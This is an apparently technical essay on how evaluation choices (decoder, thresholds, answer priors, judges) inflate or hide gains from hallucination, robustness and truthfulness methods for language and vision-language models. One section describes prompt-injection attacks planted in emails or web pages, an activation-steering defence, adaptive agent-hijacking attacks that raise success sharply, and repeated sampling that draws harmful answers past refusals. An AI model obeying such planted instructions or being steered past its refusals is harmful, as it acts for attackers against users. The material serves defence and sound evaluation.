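A bigger concern is that the formula assumes the evidence is equally spread for present and absent objects. If it were, a plot of z(TPR) against z(FPR) as the threshold moves would have a slope of 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for three language models on factual questions. The forced "Yes" provides a second point on LLaVA's greedy curve for COCO, and the slope between the two points is about 0.77. Because this slope is below 1, d′ fell from 2.75 to 2.67 even though the forced "Yes" cannot change discrimination.

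VCD still falls short after we correct for this. If we extend the greedy curve at the same slope to VCD's false-positive rate of 7.8%, it reaches a true-positive rate of about 88%, compared with VCD's 85%. On GQA, however, VCD's d′ fell by only 0.03, less than it did from forcing "Yes" alone, so there VCD looks like a plain threshold shift. *Represented but misread* (2026) also suggests caution with small differences in d′. It deliberately manipulated language models' response bias in text judgements and found that d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

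### The lean depends on the questions and the set-up

VCD's gain on COCO shrinks as the absent objects become more plausible. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was +1.5 points on the random setting, +0.4 on the popular one and −1.7 on the adversarial one. The yes rate usually rises in the same order, as *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also found, so there is less bias toward "No" to correct. A yes rate of 50% isn't necessarily the best target. On the adversarial setting, the forced "Yes" raised the yes rate from 42.6% to 50.1%, but accuracy stayed at 83.6%.

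The same model can lean towards "No" in one paper and "Yes" in another. Yin and colleagues measured a greedy yes rate of 40.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular setting. In *CAST* (2026), which uses captions to steer the model's attention towards the image, the baseline's yes rate on that setting was 54.5%, so shifting answers towards "No" could help more. CAST did shift them that way. It cut false "Yes" answers from 274 to 120 out of 1,500 and lost 83 correct "Yes" answers, raising accuracy from 86.2% to 88.6%.

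Here d′ rose too, from 2.23 to 2.45. With a slope of 0.77, a stricter threshold alone would explain about half of that rise. At CAST's false-positive rate of 8.0%, the baseline's curve would reach a true-positive rate of about 82%, while CAST reached 85%. If both runs used the same decoder, this is moderate evidence of better discrimination, even though the paper presents the result as a fix for "yes-bias".

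A balanced test can also favour a threshold that would serve users badly. With the COCO rates above, VCD beats greedy decoding only if the right answer is "Yes" for more than about 40% of questions. If that share were 10%, greedy decoding would score 95.7% and VCD 91.5%.

### Testing whether the shift depends on the object

If contrastive decoding corrects hallucinations, it should push harder against "Yes" when the object is absent. Bendre and colleagues tested this inside LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 COCO questions in POPE. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the intermediate values at each layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there.

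The margin, measured at every layer, is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The contrastive shift is the margin in the normal run minus the margin in the weakened run. The model's "Yes" answers include 3,453 correct answers and about 260 hallucinations. The AUC over these answers is the probability that the shift opposes "Yes" more strongly on a random hallucination than on a random correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 means that the shift doesn't help distinguish hallucinations from correct answers.

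| Method | AUC at the output | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

VCD's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". The model had the information needed to do better, since a simple classifier trained on its intermediate values could tell present objects from absent ones with an AUC of 0.958 by layer 8. VCD's shift peaked later, at layer 19. The weakened runs also retained much of that information, so subtracting them partly cancelled it.

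A null result can also mean that the test is not sensitive enough, so Bendre and colleagues constructed a shift that opposed "Yes" when the object was probably absent. The same test gave this shift an AUC of about 0.88. They also added a small selective component to VCD's real shift and increased it until the test detected it, which happened at 0.15 logits, about 1/24 of VCD's average shift of 3.64.

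The result is convincing for VCD's effect on hallucinations, but those are a minority of the model's errors. The AUC leaves out the 1,047 questions where the model missed an object that was present. The evidence against SID is weaker. Bendre and colleagues dismiss its AUC of 0.691 because SID pushed both groups towards "Yes" and group membership explains under 3% of the variation in its shift. But moving the threshold can cancel the push common to both groups, and the remaining difference of 1.5 logits is nearly half the median margin of 3.16. Some of that difference may only reflect confidence. If SID amplifies the model's existing margin, it pushes surer answers further, and correct answers are probably surer.

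#### Replacing the method with one number

In a second control, covering all 9,000 questions, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive shift with a constant added to every margin. A constant contains no information about any image, so it can only move the threshold. They tried each method's average shift as the constant, then searched for the constant with the highest accuracy.

| Method | Greedy | With the method | Own average as a constant | Best constant |
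|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.49% | 85.04% | 86.48% | 86.86% |
| ICD | 85.47% | 85.04% | 84.93% | 86.89% |
| SID | 85.47% | 85.89% | 86.43% | 86.89% |

The best constant in the VCD run, +0.84, scored 86.86%, higher than all three methods. SID beats greedy decoding by 0.4 points but trails it by 1.0 when the greedy baseline uses a better threshold.

The search for the constant used the test questions themselves, which inflates its measured accuracy. The effect is probably small, because the search chose only one number and used 9,000 questions, and the constants equal to each method's own average weren't chosen for their accuracy. A more serious objection is that only the baseline received a tuned threshold. Adding a constant to VCD's or SID's output might improve them too. The control shows that the published gains require no information about the image, but it doesn't show how well each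 method would do at its own best threshold. It also covers only one model on one benchmark.

### AvisC and the problem of a sampled baseline

The best counter-evidence comes from the POPE tests by Chen and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1. These are their rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B over all three settings, with d′ calculated from them:

| Decoder | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
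| Plain sampling | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% | 2.05 |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 1.99 |
| ICD | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% | 2.08 |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% | 2.18 |

AvisC found more of the present objects and raised fewer false alarms. Moving a threshold cannot do both, because a lower threshold raises both rates and a higher one lowers both. Chen and colleagues conclude that AvisC genuinely suppresses hallucinations, while SID and VCD gain from saying "Yes" more often. SID had the highest accuracy of the five, so a ranking by accuracy alone would have hidden the difference. (SID's d′ rose as well, so its gain may not be entirely a matter of bias.)

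However, less random sampling looks the same as better discrimination. Suppose the imaginary model from earlier, which is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time, is equally good on both kinds of question. Greedy decoding gives it a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, so d′ is 1.68. Sampling gives 68% and 32%, and d′ drops to 0.94, although the model's knowledge is the same. A method that only sharpened the model's probabilities would raise true positives and lower false positives, so it would appear to improve discrimination.

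AvisC's gain is small enough for this to explain it. Bendre and colleagues report a greedy accuracy and yes rate for nominally the same model and questions, which imply a TPR of 76.7% and an FPR of 5.7%, both better than AvisC's. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran the model greedily with compressed weights, and their counts give a TPR of 79.0%, an FPR of 7.5% and a d′ of 2.25. Comparisons across papers are unreliable, so neither result settles the question, but running AvisC and the baseline greedily in the same set-up would.

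### How the decoder and the prior combine

The decoder and the answer prior can each inflate a gain, and the two effects add up. Yin and colleagues ran VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B with all four combinations of decoder and answer prior. The table gives accuracy without VCD, then with it.

| Baseline | Model leans towards "No" (COCO random) | Answers nearly balanced (GQA popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% → 88.6% (+1.5) | 84.0% → 82.5% (−1.5) |
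| Plain sampling | 83.6% → 87.8% (+4.2) | 77.3% → 78.7% (+1.4) |

Using a sampled baseline instead of a greedy one added 2.7 to 2.9 points to VCD's gain, and using the questions with a "No" lean added 2.8 to 3.0. A paper with a sampled baseline on COCO would report a gain of 4.2 points, although VCD lost 1.5 points with a greedy baseline on the questions without that lean. The two sets of images also differ in other ways, so the lean may not account for all of the second effect.

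Greedy decoding becomes the weaker baseline when the prior is very strong. In the earlier example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 40% when "Yes" is right and 10% when "No" is right. These are log-odds of −0.41 and −2.20, so adding any constant between 0.41 and 2.20 makes greedy decoding answer every question correctly. The model discriminates perfectly between the two cases, but neither plain decoder's accuracy shows this.

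Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested vision-language models on 355 pairs of construction scenes, with a worker near an excavator in one image and safely away from it in the other. InternVL3.5-8B labeled all 710 images hazardous and so scored 50%. Yet it gave the dangerous scene the higher hazard score in 73.2% of the pairs. A method that only made this model answer "safe" more often could therefore show a large gain over greedy decoding.

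Matched-pair tests offer a simple safeguard against mistaking a shift in the answer prior for better discrimination. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports paired accuracy, which gives credit only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly. If the correct answers in each pair are opposite, a model that always says "Yes" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on paired accuracy.

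### Letters in multiple-choice questions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that models can also favour an option's letter regardless of its content, often "A" or the last option. If the correct answers on a test are mostly "A", a model with that preference scores higher, and a method that removes the preference will look harmful.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) measured how accuracy depends on the letter assigned to the correct answer, using 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under every letter. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letter for the correct answer.

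A model's bias score, which measures how unevenly it chooses among the answer letters, is the product of its flip rate and its skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters. A model that flips often with a mild skew can therefore get the same bias score as one that flips rarely with a strong skew.

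Calibration methods mostly reduce the skew. PriDe, as *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes it, reorders the options on a small set of questions to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option's content. It then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by this prior. Suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter, and the model gives a question 36% A, 34% B, 20% C and 10% D. Greedy decoding picks A. After the division, the scores are 0.9, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, so the answer becomes B. Batch calibration instead uses the average letter probabilities over a set of questions as the prior.

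The reversal method instead presents each question's options in both the given and the reverse order, then picks the option with the highest product of its two probabilities.

| Correction | Accuracy range across correct letters | Change in accuracy | Change in questions answered wrongly in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
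| Reversal | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal | 4.6 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and batch calibration nearly halved the range but added only half a point of accuracy, because the rotations had already placed the correct answers evenly. Letter bias can therefore affect accuracy a great deal on a test with unevenly placed answers, but very little after rotation. Reversal raised accuracy more, but it needs two runs per question. Many of the answers it made consistent were wrong, so a lower flip rate does not prove that the answers improved.

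An evaluator can rotate the answer options for both the method and the baseline, then correct the baseline's preference for certain answer letters, using an estimate from separate questions. If the method's gain disappears, it came from a shift in letter preference.

### A baseline with a tuned threshold

For yes/no questions, the corresponding baseline is greedy decoding with one added constant:

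1. Record the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" from the unmodified model for every question. The evaluator should check that these come from the tokens the model actually writes. Jayakumar and Thilak found that reading two similar-looking tokens instead turned a real yes rate of 45.2% into a false one of 76.0%, and a threshold tuned on that would be useless.
2. Choose the constant with the highest accuracy on separate questions that resemble the test, including its share of "Yes" answers.
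3. Tune a constant for the method on the same questions, and leave both constants fixed for the test.
4. Report accuracy, the yes rate, TPR and FPR for both, with and without the constants. If either rate is 0 or 1, d′ is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) handles this with a log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each count and one question to each total.
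5. Plot TPR against FPR for the unmodified model at every threshold, and mark the method's result on the same chart. Above the curve, the method finds more present objects at the same rate of false alarms.

If a hosted model doesn't return token probabilities, the evaluator can sample each question perhaps 20 times and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score, at 20 times the cost. A cheaper but rougher option is to run the baseline with a few prompts that encourage "Yes" or "No" to different degrees.

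Zhou applied the rule from the last step to attempts to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from calling safe construction scenes hazardous. Disabling parts of the network and steering its activations did not remove the bias. One correction beat the threshold curve. It changed the decision only when a classifier using the model's internal values as input classified the worker as far from the machine. At the same hazard detection rate, this increased the share of safe scenes correctly cleared from 36% to 58%. However, the classifier was trained on edited images, and on ordinary site photographs it barely distinguished compliant scenes from violations (AUC 0.521).

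## Measuring robustness on clean and altered inputs

A robustness test should catch failures like that of Zhou's classifier on ordinary photographs. It scores the same system on clean inputs and on altered ones, such as blurred images or text that contains an attack. The robustness gain is then a difference of differences:

robustness gain = (B_clean − B_altered) − (M_clean − M_altered)

B is the baseline's score and M is the method's, with higher scores better. The first bracket is the baseline's fall and the second is the method's. The same terms in a different order give

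robustness gain = (M_altered − B_altered) − (M_clean − B_clean)

which is the method's gain on altered inputs minus its gain on clean ones. A method can therefore earn a robustness gain just by doing worse on clean inputs. Suppose the baseline falls from 80% to 60% and the method from 40% to 28%. The method has a robustness gain of 8 points, although it is far worse on both kinds of input. Relative falls give the opposite verdict, because the baseline loses 25% of its clean score and the method loses 30%. Readers need all four scores to see this.

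### How the decoder changes the fall

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions. On clean inputs, its preferred answer is right 90% of the time and always has a probability of 95%. On altered inputs, its preferred answer is right 85% of the time and always has a probability of 70%. Accuracy under greedy decoding, which always picks the preferred answer, falls by only 5 points, while accuracy under plain sampling falls by 22 points, from 86% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05) to 64% (0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30).

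The method in this example only moves all the probability onto the preferred answer.

| System | Clean | Altered | Fall | Method's robustness gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 86.0% | 64.0% | 22.0 | +17.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Method | 90.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 | – |

A paper that used the sampled baseline could report that the method removes three quarters of the damage, but greedy decoding removes as much without extra computation.

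A weak decoder can also make the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs look smaller. If greedy decoding already loops on most of the clean problems in a long reasoning test, its accuracy can't fall much further on the altered ones.

### VQA-CP and gains from a reversed answer prior

The best-known warning about robustness gains comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image. Models could often guess the answer from the question alone, since the answer to "Is there a…" was usually "yes". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a test that rearranges an existing dataset, VQA v2, to penalise such guessing. It groups questions by their first few words and their answer, then randomly assigns each group to the training set or the test set. A type of question answered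 mostly "yes" in training may therefore be answered mostly "no" in the test.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that methods could exploit this reversal. One of their baselines did not use the image. For each type of question, it drew answers at random, giving more weight to those that had been rare in training. It scored 83.3% on the test's yes/no questions, higher than any published method in their comparison.

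Another baseline discarded an ordinary trained model's top answer at test time. Unlike most methods for VQA-CP, which changed the training, this one works at inference time, so we can calculate its robustness gain. The "clean" questions here are 8,000 that Teney and colleagues held out from the training set. The "other" questions are those whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number.

| Questions | System | Clean | VQA-CP test | Fall | Robustness gain |
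|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Ordinary model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 36.5 | – |
| Yes/no | Top answer discarded | 44.1% | 82.4% | −38.3 | +74.8 |
| Other | Ordinary model | 55.7% | 44.0% | 11.7 | – |
| Other | Top answer discarded | 20.9% | 22.3% | −1.4 | +13.1 |

The rule has a robustness gain of 74.8 points on yes/no questions, although it only replaces one prior with its opposite. On the other questions, it halves accuracy on the shifted test but still has a gain of 13.1 points, because it lowers accuracy on the clean questions even more.

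Most papers had missed such losses in clean accuracy because they retrained their method on VQA v2 to get a clean score. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that works by reversing the prior has less to reverse. Teney and colleagues showed this with a training penalty that discourages the model from giving the right answer when it sees a random image. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean yes/no questions by 15.2 points, but by only 1.1 points when the model was retrained on VQA v2. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, and many authors had tuned their methods on its test set.

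Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. The baseline scored 40.1% on VQA-CP and HINT scored 48.2%. HINT scored 48.0% when directed to irrelevant parts instead, and 48.1% with random parts. SCR scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in all versions. A simple penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, with no information about relevant parts, reached 48.9%.

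Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains come from regularisation, meaning that the extra training makes the model fit its training data less closely and so lose some of the old prior. In line with this, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQA v2, where the prior stays the same. HINT relied on relevant regions more often with human guidance than with random guidance, but still for only about 30% of its correct answers.

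Better use of the image could still help. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image data given to these models often lacked the relevant information. They found that such methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this.

### A defence that works under three decoders

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested a defence based on activation steering. They averaged a model's internal values over text it should obey, did the same for text it should treat only as data, and took the difference as a direction d. The defence then changes the model's internal state h at a chosen layer:

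h ← h − λ · max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) · d

The term ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the state points towards "this is an instruction", μ is the average of that term for harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The defence changes nothing unless ⟨h, d⟩ exceeds μ.

The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B with three decoders and 300 prompts. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the model did what the attacker wanted, so lower is better.

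| Decoder | Attack success, without → with | Cut in points | Relative cut | Clean tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% → 26.0% | 20.0 | 43.5% | 88.3% → 87.0% |
| Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 48.4% → 27.5% | 20.9 | 43.2% | 87.8% → 86.4% |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% → 29.8% | 22.3 | 42.8% | 86.5% → 85.1% |

A clean input contains no planted instruction to follow, so the robustness gain here is the drop in attack success. The drop is between 20 and 22 points with all three decoders, and the loss on clean tasks also varies little between them. As the temperature rises, the drop grows slightly in points and shrinks slightly in relative terms, but 300 prompts are too few to read much into either trend. Comparing the undefended model at temperature 0.7 with the defended one under greedy decoding would overstate the gain, at 26.1 points.

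The choice of attack matters much more than the choice of decoder. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated office tools. On its Slack tasks, a direction from the controlled prompts reduced attack success only from 34.6% to 33.8%, while a direction estimated from similar Slack tasks reduced it to 21.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction gave no protection against attacks adapted to the defence, whose success rate rose from 26.3% to 27.4%.

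*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports an even larger effect from changing the attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and new attacks developed for that model raised the rate to 81%. A gain that remains after a change of decoder may therefore still disappear when attackers adapt to the defence.

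### Why one greedy answer can miss failures

Most robustness tests use greedy decoding, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), and this can make a model look safer than it is. If the first token determines whether a model complies with a harmful request, and the chance of complying is 5%, the model will always refuse under greedy decoding but will comply one time in 20, on average, when responses are sampled.

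Greedy decoding can badly distort the measured benefit of a defence. If a defence lowers the probability of compliance from 60% to 40% on every request, attack success under greedy decoding falls from 100% to zero. A defence that lowers the probability from 40% to 10% has a larger benefit under sampling, but attack success under greedy decoding is zero both before and after.

#### How much safety scores vary

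Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The average share of requests with mixed labels was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

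Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but rounding differences on graphics processors can change it. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers. Many of the unstable requests were for copyrighted text, where the right response is less clear than it is for, say, a request for help with self-harm.

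For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that one sample is enough for a greedy evaluation. That is reasonable for people who decode greedily, but a greedy evaluation doesn't measure how the model behaves at temperature 1.

Average scores are often more stable than individual ones. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent's overall attack success rate changed little over three runs of the same 60 cases. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues tried 49 decoder settings on two Llama 2 models. A single answer to a harmful request was harmful about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature.

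Both results can be true because a higher temperature spreads the risk over more requests. If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 20 always succeed at a low temperature and 80 never do. At a higher temperature, 16 always succeed, 80 succeed 5% of the time and 4 never do. The average success rate for one try is 20% in both cases. With 49 tries per request, the share of requests that succeed at least once is still 20% at the low temperature but 89.5% at the higher one.

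Comparing a one-try score with a many-try score is therefore misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack, which had 392 tries per request, and 31% for a rival, which had one. In another study, attack methods had about 50 tries and the unmodified requests had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once, close to the 88% reported for the best attack, though the two figures come from different judge models. CAISI found a smaller effect in its agent tests, where average attack success rose from 57% to 80% with 25 tries.

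#### Rare failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | Any of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
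| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters to one user, but a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce about 100 harmful answers daily, on average. The right-hand column also depends heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests will appear to have failed at least once. An evaluator should read a sample of the flagged answers before trusting the score.

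Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the modified version's. An answer that the modified version is 100 times as likely to write as the original is counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

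They also used the technique to study harmful requests reworded without any attempt to trick the model. For one request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. With greedy decoding, the model would very probably refuse both versions, so a greedy test would show no fall in robustness.

#### When greedy decoding still ranks methods correctly

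Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that unlearned models often seemed to have forgotten this knowledge under greedy decoding but revealed it when sampled repeatedly. Once sampling produced the first token of the supposedly forgotten text, the model became much more confident about the rest.

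To estimate the chance of at least one leak in k tries, they sample n answers, count the c that leak, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts combinations. If 2 of 200 answers leak, the chance is 9.8% for 10 tries and 53.9% for 64.

The ranking of the unlearning methods was nearly the same for every decoder and number of tries. Greedy decoding was therefore usually enough to identify the better method, even though it greatly understated the leaks. However, the ranking of different models can change with more samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

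Scores based on many samples also need a baseline. In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, three unlearned models each output a new bus route's number in at least one of 64 samples. A model retrained without the article containing that number did so too. One correct answer in 64 is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained a fact.

### The grid to report

A robustness claim needs a score for every input condition under every relevant decoder, with and without the method. This table uses invented accuracies for a method that answers questions about images. The last two columns give the robustness gain relative to the original images.

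| Inputs | Greedy | Greedy with method | Sampling | Sampling with method | Gain, greedy | Gain, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 88% | 87% | 83% | 87% | – | – |
| Blurred images | 80% | 82% | 66% | 80% | +3 | +10 |
| Reversed answer prior | 72% | 66% | 65% | 67% | −5 | −2 |

A paper that gave only the sampled results for blurred images would report a robustness gain of 10 points. The full grid shows that the gain over greedy decoding is only 3 points and that the method makes the model more sensitive to a change in the answer prior.

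All of a method's scores should come from the same model with the same settings, since retuning for each row would hide trade-offs like the one papers missed on VQA-CP. For a safety test, the table should give attack success for a single answer and for k tries, with the same k for the method and the baseline. It should also have one row for attacks designed by someone who knows how the defence works and another for ordinary tasks without an attack.

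## Choosing the model, prompt and scoring

Even a complete grid of scores covers only one model, one prompt and one way of scoring. Changing any of these can shift the baseline score by more than the method does.

### Headroom

Headroom is the room for improvement that a baseline leaves. A model that scores 25% leaves 75 points, and one that scores 61% leaves 39. Gains usually run out well before that limit, because most methods also spoil some answers that were right. Suppose a method corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If the baseline scores a, then

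gain = 0.2 × (1 − a) − 0.1 × a

| Baseline | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +15.0 | −2.5 | +12.5 |
| 61% | +7.8 | −6.1 | +1.7 |
| 76% | +4.8 | −7.6 | −2.8 |

The same method helps the weakest model a lot and harms the strongest. In practice, the benefit may drop more steeply as models improve, since the errors a better model still makes are probably harder to correct.

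### Three methods for truthfulness

Several methods for making models more truthful became well known for their results on weak models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) retested them on stronger ones.

DoLa is contrastive decoding within a single run. It reads next-token scores from an early layer, much as the logit lens does, and subtracts them from the last layer's scores, on the theory that factual knowledge has more influence in the later layers. It originally raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score by 12 points, from about 25%.

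Inference-time intervention (ITI) is a form of activation steering that uses simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations, to find directions associated with truthful answers. ITI raised the score of Alpaca, an early chat model, by 32.6 points from a baseline of 32.5%.

A learned score adapter is a small extra network that corrects the logits, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Sun's main example, TRACE-LD, has 2.3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the model it adjusts.

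With greedy decoding and none of these methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 61% on TruthfulQA and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 76%, which is higher than Alpaca's score with ITI.

### The controlled study

Sun used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three tests: all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 500 from HaluEval QA, which tests for invented facts, and 500 from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The 15 methods included temperature and top-p sweeps, DoLa, ITI, contrastive decoding, three trained add-ons, and prompts that make the model reason or revise its answer. Six controls applied:

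- The trained methods learned from 512 HaluEval questions, none of which appear in TruthfulQA.
- Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, marked answers, with three versions of the judging prompt.
- Every method had to compete with plain decoding at several temperatures and top-p values.
- Sun also compared answers of similar length, and answers that weren't refusals, separately.
- Confidence intervals came from 10,000 resamples of the results.
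- Three random seeds showed how much scores vary by chance, which was about 1.3 points.

The table shows the main comparison, on 100 TruthfulQA questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most important score is "both", the share of answers that are true and informative, because "I don't know" is true but uninformative.

| Method | True | Informative | Both | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% | – |
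| Temperature 0.3 | – | – | 61% | +2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | – | – | 61% | +2 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% | −1 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 0.5 | 93% | 61% | 57% | −2 |
| ITI, best setting | 68% | 65% | 56% | −3 |
| TRACE-LD | 68% | 72% | 60% | +1 |
| HiddenSteer, a trained steering method | 58% | 60% | 53% | −6 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 59% | 57% | 49% | −10 |
| Self-critique, in two passes | 75% | 83% | 71% | +12 |

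Temperature 0.3 scored higher than every method in the table that edits scores or internal values. It beat greedy decoding by only two answers, which is weak evidence that 0.3 is the better temperature. TRACE-LD's one extra answer is even weaker evidence that the method helps. In a separate sweep, all seven DoLa settings scored between 58% and 60%, below greedy decoding at about 61%.

The contrastive decoding row shows how much the choice of score matters. If Sun had scored only truthfulness, the method would have gained 27 points. But the method mostly made the model more cautious. As α rose from 0.1 to 2, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%.

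#### From +7.5 to −2.0

TRACE-LD's gain depended on how Sun trained and tested it. When its training data included 27% of the TruthfulQA questions, it gained 7.5 points. With the HaluEval training data, it gained 1.0 point on 100 questions. On all 817 questions, it scored 59.1%, which is 2.0 points below greedy decoding's 61.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Sun attributes the first drop to contamination, meaning that the adapter had memorised test questions. However, a separate experiment with the same 27% overlap found a loss of 1.5 points instead of a gain, so contamination may not be the explanation. Whatever caused the drop, the result on all 817 questions gives no evidence that the adapter helps this model.

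Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the adapter's weak results, because the 43 versions Sun tried all scored within 4 points of each other. The adapter changed 15% of the tokens, and about half of those were function words such as "the", so its corrections weren't aimed at facts.

#### What a change of judge did

Sun also had different judges mark greedy decoding and TRACE-LD:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | TRACE-LD | Gain |
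|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt with a marking scheme | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

A judge's mistakes don't have to favour either side. Let a be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. The measured score is then s × a + f × (1 − a). If s and f are the same for the method and the baseline,

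measured gain = (s − f) × true gain

A judge of this kind shrinks a gain but cannot enlarge it, and can reverse it only by accepting bad answers more often than good ones. Leaving chance aside, the likely explanations for the −21 are therefore that the adapter made the answers much worse and the Llama judge did not detect it, or that the Qwen judge marked down the adapter's answers for some other reason, such as their style. Reading the answers on which the two judges disagreed could show which explanation is right.

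#### Prompts that make the model reason

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The table gives each method's gain over greedy decoding in points.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
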